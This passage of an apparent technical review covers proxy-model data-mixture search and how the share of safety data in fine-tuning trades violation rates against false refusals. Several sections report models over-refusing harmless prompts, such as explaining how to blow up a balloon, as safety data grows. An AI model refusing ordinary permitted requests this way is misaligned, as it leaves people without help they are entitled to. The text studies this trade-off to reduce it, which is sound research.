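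To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on random mixtures of Tulu 3's 17 datasets, with 200,000 examples in each run. They trained 0.5B models on 256 mixtures, 3B models on 128 and 7B models on 76, then simulated searches for the best mixture by looking up the recorded results. When the search used only 0.5B results, the 7B model trained on the chosen mixture averaged 59.19 percent over the benchmarks. When it used 7B results, the average was 59.35 percent, only 0.16 points higher. But more of the datasets affected the results at 0.5B than at 7B, while the pattern at 3B was fairly similar to that at 7B.

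Tulu 3 includes safety data, but this search did not optimize refusals. It scored each mixture by its average over benchmarks, which can hide a bad result on any one of them. The 7B mixture with the best average ranked near the bottom on HumanEval, a coding test. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers who care about particular evaluations, such as safety, may need something other than a simple mean.

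### Predicting refusal rates instead of loss

Suppose a team keeps RegMix's procedure and changes only the score, to

S = V + wF,

where V is the violation rate, F is the false refusal rate, and w is how bad a false refusal is compared with a violation. The regression needs only one number per mixture, so the procedure still works formally. Whether its answer means anything depends on the proxies, the type of regression and a new test of rank invariance.

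The proxies must be able to refuse. A 1M model will probably respond to any request with meaningless text, which neither breaks a safety policy nor counts as a refusal. V and F would then be close to zero for every mixture, and the regression would have only noise to fit. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, which they left out because even their 1B models scored close to chance. A safety search needs proxies that can follow instructions, so each run takes far more compute than RegMix's, although SFT runs are much shorter than pretraining runs.

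The regression also has to allow for the best share of safety data being an intermediate one. If more safety data lowers V and raises F, S may fall at first and rise later. A linear regression cannot represent this, because its prediction along any straight path between two mixtures only rises, only falls or stays flat. Its best mixture is therefore always at an extreme, such as 100 percent of one source or the edge of the team's allowed range. A single log-linear formula has the same problem. The team can avoid it by fitting V and F separately and adding the predictions, since the sum of a falling curve and a rising one can have its lowest point between the extremes. Separate fits also let the team change w later without training new proxies. The team would still need enough test prompts and runs to deal with the noise in both rates.

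Rank invariance for loss does not imply rank invariance for S. It can fail for S even if it holds perfectly for V and F, as these invented numbers show with w = 1:

| Safety share | Proxy V | Proxy F | Proxy S | Target V | Target F | Target S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 3 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 20% | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

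On both models, V falls and F rises each time the share of safety data increases, so each rate has a rank correlation of 1. But the larger model needs less safety data to stop most violations, and after that the extra data mainly adds false refusals. So the best share is 15 percent on the proxy but 10 percent on the target, and the rank correlation for S is only 0.6. Whether the proxy is reliable also depends on how a team weighs the two errors. If the team counts a violation as ten times as bad as a false refusal (w = 0.1), both models rank the shares 20, 15, 10 and 5, and the correlation for S is 1.

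A first test of this would need no new training. Chen and colleagues say their 460 fine-tuned models are public, and 76 of the mixtures have a model at both 0.5B and 7B. A team could give these models the same harmful and borderline prompts, measure V and F, and compute the rank correlation between the sizes for several values of w. Because the shares of other sources vary along with the safety share, the team would be testing the order of whole mixtures rather than the effect of safety data alone.

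## Why the best mixture by loss can change between small and large runs

Small runs are usually shorter than large ones, as well as having fewer parameters, and developers seldom tune their settings to the mixture. RegMix found that the ranking of its mixtures by loss stayed almost the same from 1M to 1B parameters, but other experiments have found rankings that reverse. Reversals have at least three causes: the learning rate, the length of training and the limited capacity of small models. The learning rate and the length of training can reverse a ranking even if the proxy is as large as the target.

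### The learning rate

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss on the current batch of examples. The learning rate sets how large the steps are. Researchers who compare datasets usually train every proxy at the same learning rate, because this seems fair. Wang and colleagues argue that it is the wrong comparison. As they describe the industry, a data team picks a dataset with the help of proxies, and another team then tunes the large model's settings for that dataset. What matters is how good each dataset is at its own best settings, so the data team should look for the dataset i with the lowest value of

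min over λ of L(Dᵢ; λ),

where L is the target's loss on validation text after training on dataset Dᵢ, and λ stands for the settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size.

Comparing datasets at one fixed learning rate can give the wrong ranking even when model size stays the same. Wang and colleagues trained a 125M model on DCLM, a public collection of web pages, and on a version with more of the repetitive documents filtered out. At the lower of two similar, ordinary learning rates, the original collection gave a better loss and a better average score on five benchmarks, but the filtered version did better on both at the higher rate.

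They found the same problem in a 1B model trained on mixtures of higher-quality and lower-quality web pages. At a high learning rate, the mixture with 70 percent higher-quality pages looked best. But when each mixture had its own best learning rate, the 70 percent mixture's loss was more than 0.05 above that of an even split. Mixtures with more higher-quality pages needed higher learning rates, so a single high rate favored them.

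A single training step is enough to show how this can happen. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, meaning the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Let v be the same list for the validation loss, and let H be the matrix of the validation loss's second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the parameters move. After one step at learning rate η, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in validation loss as approximately

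−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

The first term is the gain from moving in a useful direction, and it is large when lowering the loss on the training data and on the validation data requires similar changes to the parameters. The second term usually reduces that gain, because the loss curves upward and a long step overshoots. Halving the learning rate halves the first term but cuts the second to a quarter, so at low rates the first term determines which dataset is better.

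In the invented example below, dataset A has a larger first-order gain (v · g is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for B) but also more curvature (gᵀHg is 8, compared with 2 for B).

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0096 | −0.0079 | A |
| 0.10 | −0.060 | −0.070 | B |

The order flips at a rate of about 0.067, where A's extra gain equals its extra cost.

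A real run takes thousands of steps with a more complicated update rule, so the expansion explains the idea but proves little about language models. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the first term directly and summed it over the first 2,000 steps of training. At small learning rates, this sum ranked their datasets almost identically in a 125M and a 774M model (ρ above 0.98). At higher rates, the rank correlation between the proxy's actual loss and the tuned target fell below 0.4, but the summed first term still correlated with the target at about 0.88. This is good evidence that the first term still contained the useful information and that higher-order effects obscured it in the actual loss.

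Their main experiment compared 23 data recipes, which can involve filtering as well as mixing. Ten were mixtures of sources from the Pile, three were well-known web collections, six combined higher-quality and lower-quality pages in different proportions, and four removed repetitive documents with different degrees of strictness. They tuned the target separately for each recipe, trying six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

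When small proxy models were trained at the usual learning rates, their ranking of data recipes had a rank correlation below 0.75 with that of a tuned 774M target. At rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three kinds of proxy. For a 125M proxy and tuned 1B targets, it rose above 0.95 when the proxy's learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to a very small value, which the paper gives as 10⁻⁵ in one place and 10⁻⁶ in another. Lower rates also reduced regret, the gap in validation loss between the chosen recipe and the best available one. For a team that tried only the top few recipes from proxies trained at the usual rates, this gap could be more than 0.25.

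The remedy is therefore to train proxies at a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than usual. They will be bad models, but they only have to rank the data. This requires no extra computation and may even save some, since one proxy trained this way ranked the recipes with a correlation above 0.95 after about 27 percent of its training. Batch size and weight decay mattered much less. As long as the learning rate was small, the correlation stayed above 0.90 for every value Wang and colleagues tried.

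They also prove a version of the result for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. If the network is wide enough and trained for long enough, two datasets rank in the same order at a small learning rate as they would by the best loss each could achieve in an infinitely wide network. The learning rate cannot be arbitrarily small, because the model has to move far enough from its starting point for the data to matter.

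The theorem assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, that the training data cover all possible inputs, and that an infinitely wide network can represent the correct function exactly. It also assumes that fitting the training data better is the way to lower the validation loss. Ordinary text breaks the first assumption, since many different words can follow the same passage. The proof supports the explanation, but the evidence for using low learning rates with language models comes from the experiments.

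Those experiments used a single pass over pretraining data and target models of at most 1B parameters. Many of the recipes also differed widely, as RegMix's mixtures did, so a high correlation does not guarantee that a proxy can distinguish between similar recipes.

### The length of training

Proxy runs are also short, and the best mixture for a short run can differ from the best one for a long run. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of run length by keeping the model at 774M parameters and changing only the number of training tokens. They used RedPajama, a public collection with seven sources, including web pages, books, Wikipedia and code.

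They searched for a good mixture much as Li and colleagues did for fine-tuning, but with only two extra runs per source, one with more of that source and one with less. With seven sources, this takes 15 runs. They ran the search at 0.3B tokens and again at 1.2B, then trained the model on each resulting mixture at both lengths. The table gives the model's perplexity (lower is better).

| Mixture | Trained on 0.3B tokens | Trained on 1.2B tokens |
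|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, tuned at 0.3B | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| AutoScale's search, tuned at 0.3B | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| AutoScale's search, tuned at 1.2B | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each of the last two mixtures did best at the training length for which Kang and colleagues had tuned it, but by small margins of 0.18 and 0.12. At 1.2B tokens, the mixture from the shorter search still achieved about nine tenths of the other mixture's improvement over equal shares, so a team with a reasonable tolerance might count both as near-optimal. RegMix's mixture lost much more of its advantage, and RegMix's 1B test models trained on 25 times as many tokens as its proxies, whereas the longer run here was only four times as long as the shorter one.

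The explanation is that sources have diminishing returns at different rates. Kang and colleagues model the loss as a sum with one term for each source,

β₁N₁^(−γ₁) + … + βₘNₘ^(−γₘ),

where Nᵢ is the number of tokens from source i, βᵢ sets how much the source matters, and γᵢ sets how fast its benefit runs out. At the best mixture, one more token must be worth the same from every source, because otherwise the team could gain by swapping tokens between them. When the budget grows, a source with a large γ is soon nearly exhausted as a way to reduce the loss. More of the new tokens should then come from sources with a small γ.

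Suppose there are only two sources, an encyclopedia with γ = 1 and web pages with γ = 1/3, and that equal amounts are best for a run of 2B tokens. Setting the values of the next token equal gives these best mixtures for longer runs:

| Total tokens | From the encyclopedia | From web pages | Encyclopedia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1B | 1B | 50% |
| 12B | 4B | 8B | 33% |
| 80B | 16B | 64B | 20% |

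As runs get larger, the best mixture includes more encyclopedia text in total, but that text makes up a smaller share. Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated their search for the best mixture at training lengths from 30M to 1.2B tokens. Wikipedia and scientific papers had large shares in the short runs, but the share of broad web collections rose as the runs grew longer. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model can keep learning from the web collections for longer because these cover more topics and styles.

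From each row of the table to the next, the best amount of encyclopedia text grows by a factor of 4 and the best amount of web text by a factor of 8. Because these factors stay constant, a team can search for the best mixture at two short run lengths, compute each source's growth factor, and multiply until it reaches the length of the full run. Kang and colleagues used this method to predict a mixture for 3B tokens from searches at up to 0.6B. Its perplexity was 21.12, compared with 21.68 for DoReMi's mixture and 21.74 for RegMix's. They caution that the method predicts how the best shares will move but does not guarantee that the predicted mixture is optimal. It also extrapolates only the number of tokens, while other methods include model size in the formula.

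Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found a second reversal in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*. They ranked sources from the Pile by the model's loss on each, and the order in a short run reversed by the time the model had seen ten times as much data. For example, the loss on the Enron Emails collection was lower than the loss on GitHub code until about 0.95B tokens, and higher afterwards. The GitHub loss fell steadily, while the Enron loss reached its lowest point at about 0.5B tokens and then rose.

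This is weaker evidence against rank invariance than it may seem. The sources changed order by difficulty, but rank invariance is about how whole mixtures rank by merit, and a source with a low loss isn't necessarily a good one to train on. The Enron curve may also be unusual. Enron is the smallest of the 17 sources, at less than 2 GiB, so the model may have started to see the same text again and overfit, though Yuan and colleagues don't test this.

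Search methods can fail when GitHub and Enron Emails are the only training data. In that setting, 1B models averaged 33.2 percent over 13 benchmarks with RegMix's mixture and 35.5 percent with AutoScale's, compared with 37.7 percent with shares that people had chosen by hand. AutoScale's extrapolation assumes that more data from a source always lowers the loss, so it fails when adding data starts to raise the loss.

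Yuan and colleagues propose learning the mixture during a single proxy run. At each step, a small network takes the current loss on every source as input and outputs a probability distribution over mixtures. The proxy trains on a mixture drawn from that distribution, and the method adjusts the network to lower the validation loss. The resulting mixture scored 38.4 percent on the two-source test and 48.5 percent with all 17 sources, compared with 48.2 percent for RegMix on all 17.

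The method runs on a 1M-parameter proxy for 0.4B tokens, and the 1B-parameter target then trains on the final mixture for 150B tokens. The paper lists the method as having no assumptions, but it assumes that the mixture will remain good in a run hundreds of times longer. The results suggest that it often does, but they don't show that any other mixture would have been worse.

### The capacity of a small model

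The third cause is model size itself. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a small model may learn almost nothing from a small share of fact-dense data, even when the same share works well in a larger model.

The training data mixed ordinary web pages with short biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the biographies varied in wording. Each test gave the trained model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is", and checked whether the model completed it correctly. A model cannot guess random facts from general knowledge, so the score measures what it has memorized.

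All the models below trained on 32B tokens. The 70M models had 320,000 biographies to learn, and the 410M models had 1.28 million, four times as many.

| Biographies' share of the mixture | 70M models: facts recalled (%) | 410M models: facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | near 0 |
| 20% | 0.4 | near 0 |
| 25% | 0.8 | not tested |
| 30% | 7.3 | near 0 |
| 35% | 27.5 | not tested |
| 40% | 40.4 | about 80 |
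| 45% | 58.1 | not tested |

The larger models had a harder task, so comparing the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of model size. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues kept the 320,000 biographies and trained models from 14M to 410M parameters at four shares. At each share, recall stayed near zero up to some model size and then rose quickly to above 60 percent. At larger shares, smaller models could learn the facts.

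Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20 percent of the mixture, Gu and colleagues trained a 70M model for sixteen times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. It still recalled almost none of the facts.

They explain the threshold by comparing training to a knapsack problem, in which someone tries to fit the most valuable load into a bag of limited size. If the goods can be divided, the solution is to pack those with the highest value per unit of space first. The bag corresponds to the model's capacity, the amount of information it can store, and the value of a piece of information is how much it lowers the average loss over the whole mixture.

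Let r be the biographies' share, and let p be how often each fact appears within them. Storing one more bit about the biographies lowers the loss by about r · p. This value is constant, because every fact is equally common and none helps with the others. Web text works differently. A model learns its most common patterns first, and each further bit is worth less than the last. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A · M^(−α), where A and α are constants, the next bit of web text is worth

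(1 − r) · αA · M^(−α−1).

An ideal model therefore spends its capacity on web text until the next bit is worth less than a bit of biography. Only then does it start to store facts. A small model runs out of capacity before it reaches that point, so it learns no biographies at all, even if it has enough room for every one of them. Setting the two values equal gives the critical share. When the share is small, this is approximately

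critical r ∝ 1 / (p · M^(α+1)).

Gu and colleagues estimate α at about 0.28 for their web data. With that value, doubling the model's capacity cuts the critical share by a factor of about 2.4. Doubling the number of equally common facts halves p, which doubles the critical share.

They checked the exponent by training models on 10,000 biographies that appeared with very different frequencies, then finding the lowest frequency at which each model recalled 80 percent of the facts. This threshold fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28. They found a similar trend in three families of public models, including Llama 2, using Wikipedia page visits as a rough measure of how common a fact is.

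The power law fits the results in the table less well. The 410M model is almost six times as large as the 70M one, which should lower the critical share about tenfold, while four times as many biographies should raise it fourfold. The critical share for the 410M models should therefore be less than half that for the 70M models, but it is slightly higher. Part of the reason may be that the theory describes a model that has finished learning, and at the same share the 410M models had seen each biography only a quarter as often as the 70M models had. The theory is useful for expecting a threshold that tends to fall with model size, but not for calculating the share at which it occurs.

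A threshold like this can mislead a search in two ways. Suppose a team trains 70M proxies with biographies at 5 to 25 percent of the mixture. Every proxy recalls almost nothing, and larger shares only displace web text, so the search will choose the smallest share tested, although a larger model might learn a great deal from 20 percent. If the team also tries shares above 30 percent, the proxies start to learn, and the search may choose a share far higher than the large model needs. Measuring loss instead of recall doesn't solve this, because Gu and colleagues found the same sudden change in validation loss.

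Gu and colleagues tested two ways to raise the value of each fact without raising the facts' share of the mixture. One is to discard some of the facts so that the rest appear more often. The 410M models recalled almost none of the 1.28 million biographies at shares up to 30 percent, but recall rose to 37 percent when only half of the biographies were kept. When 62.5 percent were kept, recall was near zero. The other is to add very short versions of the facts, which fit more repetitions into the same number of tokens. With real Wikipedia biographies at 10 percent of the mixture, this increased the number of facts a model learned by up to 20 times.

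The transition should be more gradual in real data collections, because they contain facts and skills of many different frequencies and difficulties, so larger models cross many small thresholds at different sizes. Gu and colleagues expect the effect to persist for each fact or skill, and they found a threshold for one simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

### Which of these causes could affect safety data

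All these experiments concern pretraining, and none of them measured refusals. What they imply for safety data is therefore inference.

The learning rate probably matters because the one-step argument holds for the loss on any text, including safe responses to harmful requests. A search that trains every SFT mixture at one learning rate could therefore favor the wrong safety share. Using a tiny learning rate may not help, however, if the team measures refusals instead of loss. A model trained that way still answers most prompts as it did before, so every mixture could show nearly the same violation and false refusal rates. Low rates did improve the rankings on Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, but those benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to given answers, which can show changes too small to alter a written response. A team that wants to measure actual responses could instead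 repeat its search at a second ordinary learning rate and see whether the same safety share performs best.

The length of training probably matters too, because the parts of a safety mixture are unlikely to run out of benefit at the same rate. Repetitive refusals should behave like the encyclopedia in the example above, and the more varied answers to borderline prompts more like web pages. Suppose 10 percent refusals works best in a proxy run with 10,000 examples, which is 1,000 refusals. The same share of a run with 200,000 examples is 20,000 refusals, and if their benefit runs out quickly, the best number is below 20,000. Searching at two training lengths would show whether the best share falls as runs get longer. Safety datasets are also small, so a long run may have to repeat them, which risks overfitting.

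Capacity is the hardest to judge, because "safety data" teaches several things at once. One of them is a general habit of refusing. To learn it, the model only needs to recognize harmful requests, which it can partly do after pretraining, and produce a standard reply. In the terms of the knapsack argument, this habit takes up little space and appears very often, since nearly every refusal in the training data teaches it. Even a small proxy model should learn it from a small share of safety data.

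Detailed policy distinctions are more like the biographies, because each may appear in only a few training examples and learning one may help little with the next. For example, a policy might allow a general explanation of how a poison acts but not the dose, and make different exceptions for medicines, pesticides and fiction. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that models can store about two bits per parameter, so even a 70M model could store many thousands of yes-or-no decisions. As with the biographies, though, a small model may not learn these rules even if it has room for them, because a rule that rarely comes up does little to lower the average loss, and using the capacity for other data may lower it more.

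If so, a small proxy might learn to refuse but not when to make an exception. Adding borderline prompts would then barely improve its judgment, so the search might give them too small a share for a larger model that could learn from them. Alternatively, the proxy might learn the exceptions only when borderline prompts make up much of the mixture, and the search would then give the larger model more of them than it needs. The direction of the error depends on whether the team tries any share above the threshold at which the proxy learns the exceptions.

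Fine-tuning may also weaken the threshold or remove it. An SFT mixture often gives safety data a much larger share than pretraining gives to any small collection of facts, and the safety examples compete with other prompts and responses instead of trillions of tokens of web text. The model also starts with knowledge it can draw on, which would not have helped with the biographies because their facts were random. Testing a proxy for a threshold would take fairly little compute. If its false refusal rate stays flat as the share of borderline prompts rises, then drops suddenly at some share, its results below that share are weak evidence of how a larger model would behave with the same mixtures.

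## How refusals respond to the share of safety data at one model size

The experiments in the previous section measured loss or memorized facts. Others have measured refusals directly, usually on one model at a time. As the share of safety data rises, violations usually fall quickly and then level off, while false refusals tend to keep rising. The goal of a search over safety shares is to find one high enough to prevent most violations but low enough to limit false refusals. The best share was a few percent in some experiments and about half of the mixture in another.

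### The first few hundred examples

In an early experiment, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus up to 2,000 harmful ones with safe responses. Without safety data, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness, as scored by a second model trained on human ratings, began to fall with 100 safety examples (0.5 percent of the mixture) and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000 (2.4 to 4.8 percent). With 2,000 examples (9 percent), the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

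LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B behaved similarly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) draws a rule of thumb from this work that making refusals about 5 percent of the examples is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. The rule applies to plain requests, because Bianchi and colleagues did not test prompts with a disguised purpose.

A few hundred examples probably have such a large effect because they only have to teach the general habit of refusing described earlier. Once the model refuses obviously harmful requests, those it still has to learn to refuse are mostly ones that look innocent. To refuse those, it has to act on weaker evidence of harm, which leads it to refuse harmless requests too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes this as a broader refusal boundary that includes harmless prompts because they share words with harmful ones.

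A simple calculation shows how the exchange between the two errors worsens. Suppose a model gives every prompt a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold t. Harmful requests have normally distributed scores with a mean of 2, borderline prompts have a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then the violation rate V and the false refusal rate F are

V = Φ(t − 2) and F = 1 − Φ(t),

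where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below x. If each batch of refusals lowers the threshold by one point, the rates change like this:

| Batches of refusals added | Threshold | Violations (%) | False refusals (%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 52 |

The first batch reduces violations by 34 percentage points and increases false refusals by 2, while the third reduces violations by 14 and increases false refusals by 34. Training on borderline prompts can increase the gap between the two groups of scores, which moving the threshold cannot do. If their means differed by 3 instead of 2, a threshold halfway between them would give a rate of about 7 percent for both errors.

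Some results from real models look much like the last row, although real models do not have a single danger score. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's average rate of unsafe responses on a broader set of harmful prompts fell from 26.3 to 0.14 percent, but its false refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2 to 74 percent.

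Borderline prompts also help in practice. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared safety datasets of very different sizes on a Llama 3.1 8B model. TRIDENT-Edge has only harmful prompts, while the other two datasets in the table also have borderline ones. The rates are averages over six sets of harmful prompts and five of harmless ones.

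| Safety dataset | Unsafe responses (%) | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 |
| Their own set: 1,200 harmful, 1,200 borderline | 4.4 | 27.7 |

Using almost eight times as much of TRIDENT-Edge hardly changed either rate. On a second model, Qwen3.5 9B, it produced the usual trade-off: unsafe responses fell from 5.1 to 2.8 percent, while false refusals rose from 35.4 to 40.3 percent. More WildJailbreak data lowered both rates on the Llama model, which refusals alone would be unlikely to do. The small mixed set did well partly because the team picked short harmful prompts that covered as many kinds of risk as possible, and rewrote the borderline prompts until a safety model wrongly flagged them.

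The wording of the safe responses can change how often a model refuses, even when the prompts and the share of safety data stay the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, a safety share of 20 percent. When each safe response opened with a stock refusal and then explained the problem, the model properly answered only 39 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, refusing, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Removing the stock refusal but keeping the explanation raised this to 71 percent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one test set and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. A team that rewrites its refusals after searching for a data mixture may therefore need to repeat the search.

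### When more safety data increases violations

Too much safety data can increase violations as well as false refusals, particularly when a team fine-tunes a model that has already had safety training. The threshold calculation includes only the increase in false refusals. Training a safety-trained model on harmless tasks like mathematics can weaken its refusals. Developers often respond with replay, which means mixing earlier training data, or something like it, into the new run so that the model does not forget.

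Few developers release their original safety data, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model generate its own. The model writes harmful prompts and answers them, a second model flags the unsafe answers, and safe answers replace those. Fang and colleagues mixed this data with examples from the new task, varying the safety data from 0 to 30 percent of all examples in a run. They tested a 7B OLMo 2 model and an 8B Llama 3 model.

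A safety data share of 10 percent worked best. With grade-school mathematics as the task, it cut OLMo 2's violation rate on WildJailbreak prompts from 2.94 to 1.67 percent. Beyond 10 percent, harmfulness often rose again. Llama 3's violation rate rose from 0.86 percent at the best share to 8.07 percent at a share near 30 percent, and from 0.62 to 4.54 percent with harder mathematics problems. Using no safety data was still much worse, as the same model's violation rate reached about 23 percent when it trained on grade-school mathematics alone.

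Fang and colleagues suggest that adding a lot of data introduces noise that makes it harder for the model to distinguish what to refuse, but they don't test this. A change in the makeup of the safety data might also contribute. The researchers try to take half of the safety examples from prompts that the model originally answered unsafely, but usually less than a tenth of its answers are unsafe. A high share of safety data could use up these prompts, leaving mostly ones that the model already answered safely. The prompts answered unsafely had a large effect on Llama 3, whose average violation rate was 4.99 percent when Fang and colleagues discarded them and 0.58 percent when they kept them with corrected answers.

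The experiments measured harmful responses and task accuracy but not false refusals. If a team counted both harmful responses and false refusals as errors, the best share of safety data might be below 10 percent.

The choice of safety data can matter more than its share. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response, averaged over the tasks and three sets of prompts.

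| Safety data added, about 1 percent | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 |
| BeaverTails, random examples | 59.2 | 50.1 |
| BeaverTails, examples chosen by DataRx | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Aegis, random examples | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| Aegis, examples with the longest responses | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Aegis, examples chosen by DataRx | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Random examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, nearly tripled Llama 3's violation rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy data. Fang and colleagues also found that BeaverTails, at a 10 percent share, raised Llama 3's average violation rate from 6.3 to 31.6 percent.

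DataRx aims to select examples that teach the model something it does not yet do. It compares the model's internal activations for the dataset's safe response with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt, and picks the examples where the safe response shows a much stronger pattern of refusal. A simpler test by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea. They split the harmful prompts in Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired every prompt with the same one-line refusal. In all three models they tried, training on the prompts the model had answered reduced violations more than training on those it had refused.

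They also varied the safety share, using mathematics as the task. Raising the share of BeaverTails made the models less safe, so a search that minimized violations would have chosen none of it. A little Aegis data reduced violations sharply, but adding more sometimes increased them again, perhaps because the models overfitted to a narrow range of risks. In general, a lower violation rate came with a higher false refusal rate on XSTest. The best safety share found by a search therefore applies to one dataset and one way of sampling it. If a team changes either between the proxy and the target, differences in safety may not come from model size alone.

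### When refusals crowd out ordinary answers

Adding refusals also lowers the share of training examples that show the model answering. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) saw the effect of this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, where they safety-trained a 1.7B model for Brazilian Portuguese. They increased the number of harmful prompts from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals from them, but kept the general data at 200 examples. The share of general data fell from about 49 percent to 10.6 percent, and false refusals nearly doubled to 50 percent.

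They then raised the general data to 1,700 examples, which restored its share to about 49 percent. False refusals fell to 23.5 percent, although the model still trained on as many refusals as before. Most of the remaining mistakes they describe involved requests such as how to help a friend in crisis. Adding more examples of helpful answers to such requests lowered the rate to 11.8 percent.

Because several things had changed between versions, Menezes and colleagues ran a more controlled scan. They used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests throughout, and varied only the amount of general data. The second column below is calculated from those numbers.

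| Share of general data | Share of refusals | Harmful prompts refused, of 16 | Harmless prompts refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 | 4 |

The false refusal rate fell from 32.4 to 5.9 percent as general data rose to half of the mixture, then went up to 11.8 percent at 60 percent general data, a difference of two prompts. The 95 percent confidence intervals for those last two results are roughly 2 to 19 percent and 5 to 27 percent, and each result comes from a single training run, so there is little reason to think that 60 percent is worse than 50. The earlier drop from 11 false refusals to 2 is much more convincing.

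Menezes and colleagues recommend 40 percent general data, but their scan does not show whether 40 percent is better than 30 or 50. They later tested their final model, which was trained on about 48 percent general data, on larger sets of prompts. It refused 97.2 percent of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2 percent of 184 harmless ones. They note that the best share could differ for models of other sizes.

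### Carrying over a share or a number

The target's run is usually longer than the proxy's, so a team has to decide how to interpret the proxy's result. Suppose again that 1,000 safety examples worked best in a proxy run of 10,000 examples, and that the target will train on 100,000.

| | Proxy run | Target, same share | Target, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
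| Other examples | 9,000 | 90,000 | 99,000 |
| Safety share | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Both targets match the proxy, but one has ten times as much safety data as the other. If violations depend only on the number of safety examples, the 10 percent recipe has 9,000 unnecessary ones, which may cause false refusals. If violations depend on the share, the other data in the 1 percent recipe may outweigh the refusals. Most of the experiments above don't settle this choice. Bianchi and colleagues kept the general data fixed while adding safety data, and Fang and colleagues kept the length of the run fixed, so the number and the share rose together in both.

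Research on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, suggests that a very small number of safety examples can be enough. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7B model separately on ten examples from each of three safety datasets. The base model responded safely to 38.3 percent of harmful prompts on average. Training on ten examples raised this to between 88.4 and 98.2 percent, depending on the dataset, and training on about a thousand raised it to between 98.4 and 99.5 percent. They conclude that the training mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

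This activation was crude, because the base model had answered every harmless XSTest prompt but answered only 30 to 52 percent after training on ten examples. It answered 81 percent after training on one of the full datasets, which teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful. When the training used only ten examples from that dataset, all of them harmful requests, it answered 44 percent.

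Xie, Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone, so the safety share was 100 percent whether they used ten examples or a thousand. The result depended on the wording of the examples as well as their number. In a lighter form of fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, the model's safety rate was 38.3 percent after training on a full dataset and 98.7 percent after training on the same dataset rewritten in the model's own words.

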